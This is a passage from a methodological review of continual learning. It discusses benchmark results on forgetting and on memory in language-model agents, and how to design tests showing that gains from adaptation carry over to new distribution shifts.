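Stability measures how much training on other groups lowers the agent's accuracy on group k. Interference, I_k, is the average drop in accuracy below B_k before the agent has trained on group k. Forgetting, F_k, is the drop from A_k to the accuracy at the end of the sequence. Improvements count as zero in both measures. Stability is −(I_k + F_k), so its best possible value is zero.

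In the workflow sequence, for example, the original agent solved 53.8% of the tasks in which users left out details. Training on those tasks with GEPA raised this to 69.3%, a plasticity of 15.5 points. After training on the second group of tasks, the agent's accuracy on the first fell to 56.3%, a loss of 13 of the 15.5 points it had gained.

The loss came from a change in how often the agent asked for clarification. In the first group, GEPA's new instructions raised this from about 4–6% of attempts to 29.8%. In the second group, users had already given every detail, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. GEPA rewrote the instructions to tell the agent to act at once, and the agent then asked for clarification in only 11.2% of attempts at the first kind of task.

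Storing separate memories didn't solve this problem. The two groups involved the same tools and almost identical wording, so ReasoningBank couldn't separate them by similarity. At the end of the sequence, 52% of attempts at tasks with missing details retrieved a memory from the other group, and ReasoningBank's gain on those tasks had fallen from 12.5 points to 4.5. Retrieval worked better in the domain sequence, where the tasks looked very different. Once the agent had trained on a group there, it never retrieved a memory from another group and showed no forgetting.

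The share of the instructions given to each task also matters. In the topic sequence, GEPA's rules for the first database shrank from 100% to 40% of the strategy section as it added rules for the other databases, and the gain on the first database fell from 7.5 points to −2.0. In the domain sequence, however, GEPA kept all its rules for the science experiments and added new sections below them.

Chen and colleagues find that higher plasticity goes with lower stability, but their measures exaggerate this trade-off. A lucky score just after training raises A_k, which increases both measured plasticity and measured forgetting. Because only drops in score count, random variation also makes stability look worse. If chance alone gave the difference between two tests a standard deviation of 2 points, measured forgetting would average 0.8 points even if nothing had changed. That can't explain a loss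 of 13 points, but it could explain much of ReasoningBank's stability of −1.1 in the topic sequence.

The order of the tasks also affected the result. Mixing the four groups of the compound sequence evenly, instead of training on one group at a time, reduced GEPA's final gain from 5.8 points to 0.9. Training on one group at a time apparently made it easier to write useful rules, even though later training overwrote some of them.

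### Notes that get worse with each rewrite

An agent's memory can deteriorate even when the kind of task never changes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that repeatedly condense their experience into general lessons. Many of the tests used puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

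One test began with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without a memory. The model then received the correct solutions one at a time and updated its lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle. The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share the model failed, but the experiment shows that this was roughly the share it solved.

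The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage, because the researchers had chosen puzzles that the model had already solved, and some of those solutions may have been lucky. A larger test gives a fairer estimate, using 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could each solve without a memory in at least one of ten attempts. Average accuracy fell from 58.5% without a memory to 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten, a total drop of about 20 points.

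The researchers then changed how new experience entered the memory. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 steps on a stream of such puzzles.

| What the agent may do after each task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
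| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewriting lessons does harm because each version may drop a detail or a condition, and the next version is based on what remains. A lesson that was right for one type of puzzle can become a general rule that is wrong for others. Hiding the old lessons helped, which suggests that mistakes in them also affected new ones. But even then the agent did worse than with the original records, so some information was lost the first time it condensed them.

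Original records also helped on simulated household tasks. GPT-5.4-Mini, a smaller model, solved 54% of them without a memory, 90% with all the records in its context, and between 58% and 79% with three methods that turn records into lessons. This fits the good results of the full history in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark. But ACE's lessons worked better than the records on tasks that involve everyday apps, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 68% without a memory, 66% with all the records and 74% with the lessons.

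More capable models can still lose some of their gains even when they manage their own memory. Zhang and colleagues let four models freely inspect, revise and delete memory entries. The table shows the models' accuracy on the puzzle stream.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
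| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models declined from their best point. The researchers picked that point after seeing the scores, which makes the decline look somewhat larger than it was. Two models ended 10 points lower than they scored with no memory, one ended level, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points ahead. A test that stopped at the best point would have shown a gain for every model.

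### Feedback on tasks that come back

The clearest positive result comes from an agent that was given each task four times. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested agents as bank employees serving simulated customers. The agent can search about 700 documents that contain the bank's rules, and it succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the correct state.

The researchers compared an agent without a memory with two versions that wrote rules after each conversation. One version was told only whether it had succeeded, while the other also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agents attempted all 97 tasks once before repeating any, and the customers' exact words varied between trials. The table shows average success over the four trials.

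| Model | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

With corrections, the normalised gains are about 11% for Mistral Large and 20% for Claude Sonnet 5, out of a maximum of 100%. These averages include the first trial, when the agent couldn't have learned anything. By the fourth trial, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 48 of the 97 tasks, up from 26 in the first.

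Mistral Large gained 3.9 points from the verdict alone, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 7.2. Corrections helped much more, unsurprisingly, because they contained the solution to a task that would appear again.

The first round of trials is a rough test of whether rules learned on one task help with another, because by its end the memory held lessons from nearly all the other tasks. Yet Mistral Large with corrections solved only 9 tasks in that round, compared with 6 without a memory, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26, compared with 22. Tablan and colleagues regard both differences as noise and suggest that each task depends on its own decisive rule.

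This explains much of the contrast with Chen and colleagues' results. The bank's agents faced the same problems again under the same rules, with the correct solution in their notes. Chen and colleagues' agents found out only whether they had succeeded, and then faced different tasks as the type of work changed. An operator whose customers keep making the same requests can expect results more like the bank's.

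Mistral Large also improved when it read the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had written. Its success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, higher than with its own rules. But Claude Sonnet 5 had written them while working on the same 97 tasks, so this shows that the rules can help another model, not that they help with new tasks. Each condition had only one run, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

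Feedback can also raise scores without lasting learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional assignments with five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The agents were tested in one run where they could submit their work only once, and in another where they received feedback after a failed submission and could try again. The median gain with feedback and retries was 5.3 points across 17 combinations of model and harness. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the levels in the run with feedback.

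The agents kept their memory in both runs, so the 5.3 points measure the value of feedback and a second attempt. As the paper points out, measuring the value of memory across assignments would require a run that resets the agent's memory to its original state before each one.

The results for the separate levels can't replace that run. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed the first level of 86% of the assignments but all five levels of only 23%. The decline looks steep because an agent counts as failing every level it doesn't reach. When it did reach a level, it passed 66% of the time at level two, 69% at level three, 85% at level four and 70% at level five. These rates don't show learning either, because the assignments in which it got that far were probably easier.

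### Memory against weight updates

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) compare written memory with weight updates on the same stream of tasks, and separate returning tasks from new ones, in *Continual-ARC*. They note that earlier agent benchmarks, including AgentCL and PATH-Bench, use a fixed pool of tasks that appear once or return unchanged. When a task returns unchanged, a remembered answer can look like a learned skill. Their stream has 25 kinds of ARC puzzle, each with its own rule, and every kind appears eight times with a new grid each time.

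The agent pays for help. A wrong answer or an extra example costs 1 unit, and failing to solve the puzzle costs 16. After 200 puzzles, the researchers freeze the agent and test it on new puzzles of the 25 known kinds and on 100 puzzles with rules it has never met. They compare its spending with that of the same agent after a reset that removes everything it learned:

share saved = (spending after reset − spending)/(spending after reset).

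An agent that spends 30 units where its reset version spends 40 has saved 25%.

The table gives the share saved by two models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. The stored examples come from a simple program that keeps every example the agent has paid for and shows it again for free. The program library also has the model write code for each kind of puzzle, checks the code against the examples and reuses it.

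| What carries over | Qwen, known kinds | Qwen, new kinds | GLM, known kinds | GLM, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own notes | −1% | −1% | 12% | 0% |
| Stored examples | 37% | −1% | 44% | −2% |
| Program library | 65% | 3% | 81% | 5% |
| Trained weights | 57% | 29% | not tested | not tested |

The agents' own notes did worse than a program that only stored examples, although GLM's notes saved an average of 25% on known kinds of puzzle over three runs. GLM wrote a rule for every kind of puzzle, but the harness showed it only six entries at a time and selected them before the next puzzle was known. GLM therefore saw the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a kind of puzzle returned.

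Better instructions largely fixed this. When the researchers told GLM to write a program for each kind of puzzle, test it and save it, its saving on known kinds of puzzle rose to 74%. With similar guidance, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saved 62% to 72% in three harnesses, compared with no measurable saving without it. Qwen still saved almost nothing when it had to write its own notes. Even with guidance, no agent that relied on notes saved a measurable amount on new kinds of puzzle.

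Only weight updates clearly helped on new kinds of puzzle, with a saving of 29% (95% confidence interval 23% to 35%). As Qwen worked through the stream, GLM supplied the reply it would have given at each step, and training adjusted a small set of added weights to make Qwen imitate those replies. With puzzles from two users, and so 50 kinds instead of 25, the saving rose to 40%. Puzzles from four users brought no further improvement.

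Part of this gain came from a weak baseline. Untrained Qwen had trouble using the harness and solved only 18 of the 100 new puzzles in it, compared with 31 in a simpler set-up without it. After training, it solved 47 to 52. The improvement is therefore about 30 points over the untrained model in the same harness, but only 16 to 21 over the untrained model in the simpler set-up.

The stronger teacher, GLM, also matters. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers had GLM write notes for Qwen and gave both models the expert guidance. This saved 34% on known kinds of puzzle but nothing measurable on new ones, so GLM's help alone doesn't explain the advantage of training. But the notes came from GLM's own attempts, whereas training used GLM's replies to situations Qwen had reached, which probably taught Qwen more about its own mistakes. The researchers' first attempts to train Qwen without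 a teacher failed. An operator with access to GLM could also use it directly, since it solved nearly every puzzle in the stream.

The puzzle rules never changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents with trained weights would do better than agents with notes when a database changes or when two jobs require opposite behaviour. Asawa et al. and Chen et al. tested such changes, but only on agents with fixed weights.

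## How should a test be built to show that a gain will carry over to new conditions?

Suppose an adapting model beats its static counterpart by 10 points on one stream. The method may have handled the shift well, but the gain could also arise because the researchers tuned the method on that stream or gave it more labels, or because the stream contains long runs of the same label. A good test rules out these other explanations one at a time, then repeats the comparison on enough separate shifts to estimate the gain on a new one.

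### Fix the claim before seeing the scores

A test needs a more specific claim than "adaptation helps under drift". For gas sensors, the claim might be that, on arrays of a certain type in their first three years of use, a method is on average at least 1 point more accurate than a network retrained every three months. This specifies the rival, the measure, the smallest gain that matters to the operator, and the population of shifts, meaning all the changes to which the claim should apply. The researchers should also decide in advance how to pick shifts from this population (for example, every array that a plant installs in a given year) and which statistical test to use.

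These decisions prevent researchers from finding a gain by choosing the data after seeing the scores. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* shows how easily that could happen. It compares two drift detectors, DDM and CUSUM, each attached to the same naive Bayes classifier, on three selections of three data sets. DDM wins on forests, gases and ozone. The detectors perform about equally well on weather, network intrusions and internet use. CUSUM wins on room sensors, flight delays and poker hands. A paper could have reported only one of these selections without looking unusual.

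### Tune on some kinds of shift and test on others

The test should include a held-out shift, which is a kind of change that played no part in designing or tuning the method. Otherwise, a gain may come from settings that happen to suit the test.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured how much the choice of settings matters for static models that learn from several sources of images, called domains, and must then classify images from a new one. The study compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven data sets, training 45,900 networks in all. The table shows the results on coloured handwritten digits for one specialised method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every domain.

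| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | −0.2 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% | +2.1 |
| Labelled images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | +11.7 |

Researchers who tuned on the test domain would have credited IRM with a gain of almost 12 points. An operator without labels from that domain would have gained about 2 points at most, and even that could be noise. Across all seven data sets, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than 1 point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. Tuning an adapting model's step size or reset interval on the test domain inflates its measured gain in the same way.

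It's safer to divide the kinds of shift into three groups, one for developing the method, one for choosing its settings and one for the final test. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes a similar arrangement, with one environment set aside only for choosing settings. Each group must contain different kinds of shift, because if researchers tune on light fog and test on dense fog, a gain shows only that the settings suit fog. The groups could contain different arrays and causes of drift for sensors, or different kinds of job for agents.

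A random search for good settings can also do well by chance, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times, including the search. They recommend that researchers clearly mark any result that relied on test-domain labels and state how often they consulted those labels.

A drawback of tuning on other shifts is that the best settings can vary. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, studied image models that learn a new task from a few labelled examples. The best number of passes through those examples ranged from 15 to 40 across ten tasks from one collection of satellite images. They therefore suggest combining the predictions of models trained with a range of settings. On the satellite images, nine combinations of settings scored between 42.5% and 71.0%, and the combined predictions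 scored 70.7%. This avoids the need to pick a setting, but takes several times as much computation.

### Give both models the same resources

An adapting model may also be more accurate because it has more data, labels, computing time or weights. The table lists comparisons that help rule out these explanations.

| Rival | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Rule that repeats the last observed label | The labels come in runs |
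| Static model retrained at intervals on the same data and labels | Any model would have benefited from the new data |
| Adapting model that resets at fixed intervals | Short-term adjustment produces the whole gain |
| Static model with as many weights | The adapting system is larger |
| Static model with as much computing time | Extra computation produces the gain |

Researchers can easily forget to match the models in size. In the gas-sensor study, the network with context had 14,315 weights and the plain network had 7,575, so Warner and colleagues had good reason to test an enlarged plain network too. If an adapting model takes three times as long as a static one, researchers could match computing time by comparing it with the combined predictions of three static models.

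Language-model agents need similar controls. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving the stateful and stateless runs the same model, tools, context length and amount of compute. Comparing a memory system with an agent that reads its full history shows whether the system adds anything beyond more text. A further comparison with an agent that can search a fixed collection of documents shows whether adding new experience helps.

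### Four diagnostic runs

Even a fair comparison with held-out shifts does not show what the model adapted to. Four further runs help show this by keeping the method and settings the same but changing the data or stopping the updates. The examples below use invented figures and start from the 10-point gain at the beginning of this section, from 70% for the static model to 80% for the adapting model.

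The test should include a stream without shift, in which both models receive new items from the original conditions. If the adapting model gains 6 points here, it probably needed more training, and the shift may account for only about 4 of the 10 points gained under shift. If it loses 2 points here, an operator whose conditions are normal 90% of the time would lose an average of 0.8 points by adapting (0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8).

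One test is to run both models again on the same items in shuffled order. If the static model classifies each item separately, its average accuracy can't change, so any difference points to a mistake in the test code. Suppose the adapting model gained 10 points in the original order. If it still gains 10 after shuffling, it has adjusted to the new data as a whole and didn't need to follow changes over time. If it gains only 1, the other 9 points depended on the order. The model may have followed a real change or exploited runs of the same label.

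Testing on slightly later items, as Hammoud and colleagues did, helps to tell these two explanations apart, as long as conditions stay similar over the time gap. *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) also stresses this requirement.

One shuffle may give an unusual result, so researchers should shuffle the data many times. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (2017) uses repeated shuffles to check suspected drift. The method trains a classifier on data from before the suspected change and measures its error on later data, then does the same with shuffled data. Without drift, the errors should be similar. Gains can be tested in the same way. If the gain in the original order is larger than in each of 99 shuffles, the one-sided p-value is 1/100. This would be good evidence that order matters on this stream, but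 not that it matters on others.

Žliobaitė's controlled reorderings, which *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) also describes, keep neighbouring items together. They show whether the gain depends on the order in which the changes occurred.

To check whether the gain lasts without further updates, researchers can freeze a copy of the adapting model halfway through the stream and test it on the second half. Suppose the original static model scores 65% there, the frozen copy 76% and the model that continues to adapt 78%. The frozen copy achieves 11 of the adapting model's 13 points of gain, so a single period of adaptation might be enough. If the copy instead scored 60%, what it learned in the first half would be lowering its accuracy in the second, and the gain would depend on continued updates.

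It can be worth freezing the model at several points, because an early gain may not last. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* tested Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories, on the same 50 questions at several stages. With a memory limit of 8,192 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), the average gain over an agent without accumulated memories was 7.1 points after 64 training dialogues. This became a loss of 10.4 points after 128 dialogues and 13.9 points after 256. The memory never reached its size limit, so lack of space can't explain the decline. Researchers also need to check that a frozen agent has stopped learning, because Mem0 continued to store memories during the test questions, which produced small differences even before any training.

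At the end of the stream, both models receive new items from the conditions in which the static model was trained. Testing the adapting model with its updates switched off measures how much it has forgotten, and switching them back on shows how quickly it recovers. A loss of accuracy that disappears within a day may be acceptable, unless accuracy matters most on that first day.

This run also checks for a safety problem. The forgetting that Maharana and colleagues warn about can affect abilities that developers verified before deployment, in which case the original test results no longer apply to the model in use.

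### Count the shifts, not the items or training runs

To test whether a gain generalises, researchers need many independent shifts and should count each one as a single observation, like the periods in the gas-sensor study. For each shift, they can average the gain over all the items and training runs, then analyse those averages.

Luo and colleagues compared methods on 6,000 tasks and found that the practical advantages of elaborate methods over simple fine-tuning were often negligible. The large sample is useful because accuracy can vary widely from task to task. When a model learned from one satellite image per class, the 95% interval for its accuracy on a single task ran from below 50% to above 80%. But the benchmark draws its tasks from ten data sets, so it provides only ten observations for a claim about a new data set.

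With gains from K independent shifts, a 95% prediction interval for the gain on one new shift is

mean ± t·s·√(1 + 1/K),

where s is the standard deviation of the K gains and t is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, 1/K reflects uncertainty about the average gain, and 1 reflects the variation of individual shifts around that average.

Across the eight periods of the gas-sensor study, the mean gain was 1.3 points, with a standard deviation of 2.0. With K = 8, t is 2.36, and the prediction interval runs from about −3.6 to +6.3 points, so an operator entering a new period could see a moderate loss as well as a substantial gain. This interval and the calculations that follow are not in the paper by Warner and colleagues.

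More periods would narrow the interval only a little. Even if researchers knew that the mean and standard deviation were exactly right, it would still run from about −2.5 to +5.2 points. About a quarter of new periods would show a loss, as two of the eight periods in the study did. A real average gain can therefore still leave a considerable risk of loss in the next period.

Researchers can also estimate how many shifts they need to detect an average gain μ. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it exists), the approximate number is

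K = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/μ)².

For the gas-sensor figures, this gives about 18 shifts. The number rises to about 20 because researchers must estimate s from the same data. With eight shifts, the power would be below 40%, so a test would probably miss a true average gain of 1.3 points. Detecting an average gain of 1 point would take just over 30 shifts.

These calculations assume that the gains are roughly normally distributed and that the tested shifts are an independent sample from the same population as future ones. The required number of shifts also depends on a standard deviation estimated from only eight periods. The 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation is about 1.3 to 4.0 points, so the required number could be anywhere from about 10 to more than 70. Twenty is therefore a starting point, and researchers should revise it after a larger pilot study.

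Independence is the least realistic assumption here, because all eight periods come from the same array. If the gains in any two periods have a correlation of ρ, then K periods provide about as much information about the average gain as

K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.2, eight periods are worth only 3.3. Even an endless series from one array would never be worth more than 1/ρ, or five. Six independent arrays with eight periods each would be worth about 20. For the claim about future arrays, recording several arrays is therefore much more useful than recording one for longer.

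*The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022) based its sample size on the right unit, the set of tasks. A power analysis of pilot data showed that 21 sets were needed for 80% power. The researchers then discarded the pilot data and generated new sets for the main experiment, so the pilot data couldn't influence its result. They also compared the effect of changing the task order with the variation between random seeds.

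### What makes a data set harder in a useful way?

A harder data set is useful if it exposes weaknesses that easier ones don't. A longer stream can do this, because some methods collapse only after many updates. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* lists 16 popular streams. Ten have fewer than 50,000 items, and only two have more than a million.

A long stream still won't test adaptation if a static model can handle everything in it. To check for this, the same review suggests training a separate classifier for each set of conditions and another on all of them together. If the combined classifier is as accurate as the separate ones, a model doesn't need to forget old conditions to handle new ones. If the separate classifiers are more accurate, the same input probably has different correct answers at different times, and adaptation can help.

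The test must also leave room for improvement above the static model's score. Suppose the static model scores 60% and a model trained on plenty of labelled data from the new conditions scores 75%. An adapting model could then probably gain up to about 15 points. If the model trained on the new conditions scores only 61%, the data are hard mainly for reasons other than the shift, such as noise, and even excellent adaptation would gain little.

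The test should include gradual, sudden and recurring changes. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a way to simulate concept drift and control its speed. The inputs stay the same, but a new labelling rule replaces the old one with probability α_t at time t. If α_t rises slowly from 0 to 1, the change is gradual, and if it jumps to 1, the change is sudden. Lowering it to 0 again would bring back the old rule. Because researchers know when each change starts, they can measure how long a model takes to respond.

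Real changes also tend to have several causes at once. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) simulates changes in class proportions, swapped labels, reordered input features and missing ranges of feature values. It repeats each test with random variations, which makes the conclusions less likely to depend on one lucky arrangement. But each run contains only one change, whereas a gas sensor may age while the mix of gases is also changing. Testing each cause alone and then both together would show whether a method that handles them separately fails on the combination.

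Simulated changes may not resemble real ones. According to *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023), this concern applies even when researchers simulate drift by reordering real data, because they can't easily tell whether the drift is realistic in type or strength.

Recording data under controlled physical conditions avoids part of this problem. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* used an optical sensor to record about a million passages by flying insects over about three months, while varying the temperature from 20 to 40 °C and the humidity from 20% to 90%. Temperature affects how fast insects beat their wings, which is one of the main clues to their species. The measurements are real, and the researchers know what changed and when. They also know the correct labels because they kept each species in a separate container.

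Finally, the test should delay labels by as long as they would be delayed in practice. A method that gains 8 points with immediate labels but nothing with delayed ones isn't suitable for a lender that learns about defaults after a year.

Testing a method on twenty moderately difficult shifts with different causes would provide better evidence that its gain generalises than testing it on one extremely difficult shift. A method that raises accuracy from 2% to 20% on severely corrupted photographs may not improve accuracy at all on a set of photographs in which the class proportions have changed.

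### What if the future is unlike every test?

No finite set of shifts can represent everything that might happen. A hospital could test a model on 20 past changes and then face a new disease. The prediction interval wouldn't account for this, because it is calculated as if the next shift comes from the same population as the earlier ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly argue that each method for generalising to new domains relies on something staying the same between domains, and that researchers can't test in advance whether it will.

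This is a good reason to make narrower claims. A claim about one type of gas sensor, used indoors within a certain temperature range, is easier to test than a claim about sensor drift in general. Operators can also tell when they have left the conditions the evidence covers. Testing on the latest data can then give some idea of how well a method will perform in the near future. But *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* notes that a short test period gives a noisy estimate, while a long one leaves less recent data for training and tends to overestimate the error.

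An operator can continue the test after deployment by running the adapting model beside a static copy. At first, the static copy makes all the decisions and the operator only records the adapting model's answers. If the adapting model does well, it can take over a small share of the decisions and later a larger one. Running both models takes more computing power, but the operator can measure the gain under real conditions before relying on it.

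Comparing an adapting model with a static copy needs few labels, because items on which both give the same answer don't affect the gain. Suppose the models disagree on 6% of items, and the operator labels a random 400 of these. If the adapting model is right on 60% of them and the static copy on 30%, the estimated gain is 0.06 × (60% − 30%) = 1.8 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.5 points. If the 400 items were instead chosen at random from all items, the margin would be about 2.3 points, too wide to tell whether there was any gain.

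A side-by-side comparison can still mislead if the models' decisions affect the data. For example, a lender sees repayments only on the loans it approves, so if the static copy makes the decisions, it determines which labels are available. The adapting model may then look better or worse than it would if it made the decisions itself.

The operator also needs a rule, chosen in advance, for reverting to the static copy. For weekly checks, a sequential test is better than an ordinary 5% test because it controls the risk of a false alarm over the whole period. With the ordinary test, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, if the weekly tests were independent and the two models equally accurate.

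*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) develops a sequential test for models that adapt without labels. The test estimates the adapting model's risk, or average error, partly from how uncertain the model is. It raises an alarm when the lower bound on this risk exceeds the upper bound on the original model's risk under the original conditions. An alarm therefore means that performance is worse than it was at launch, but the static copy might not do better now, since the new data may be harder for both models. Labelling some of the items on which the models disagree would help the operator decide whether to revert.

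Signs of collapse may call for faster action. Lim and colleagues found that their measure of how strongly predictions concentrate on a few classes tracked accuracy on a hard stream, so an operator without labels could use it as an early warning. But predictions may also concentrate because one class has become more common. The static copy may be out of date by the time the warning appears, so the operator should also keep recent versions of the adapting model that passed their checks and compare them with the static copy before choosing which to restore.
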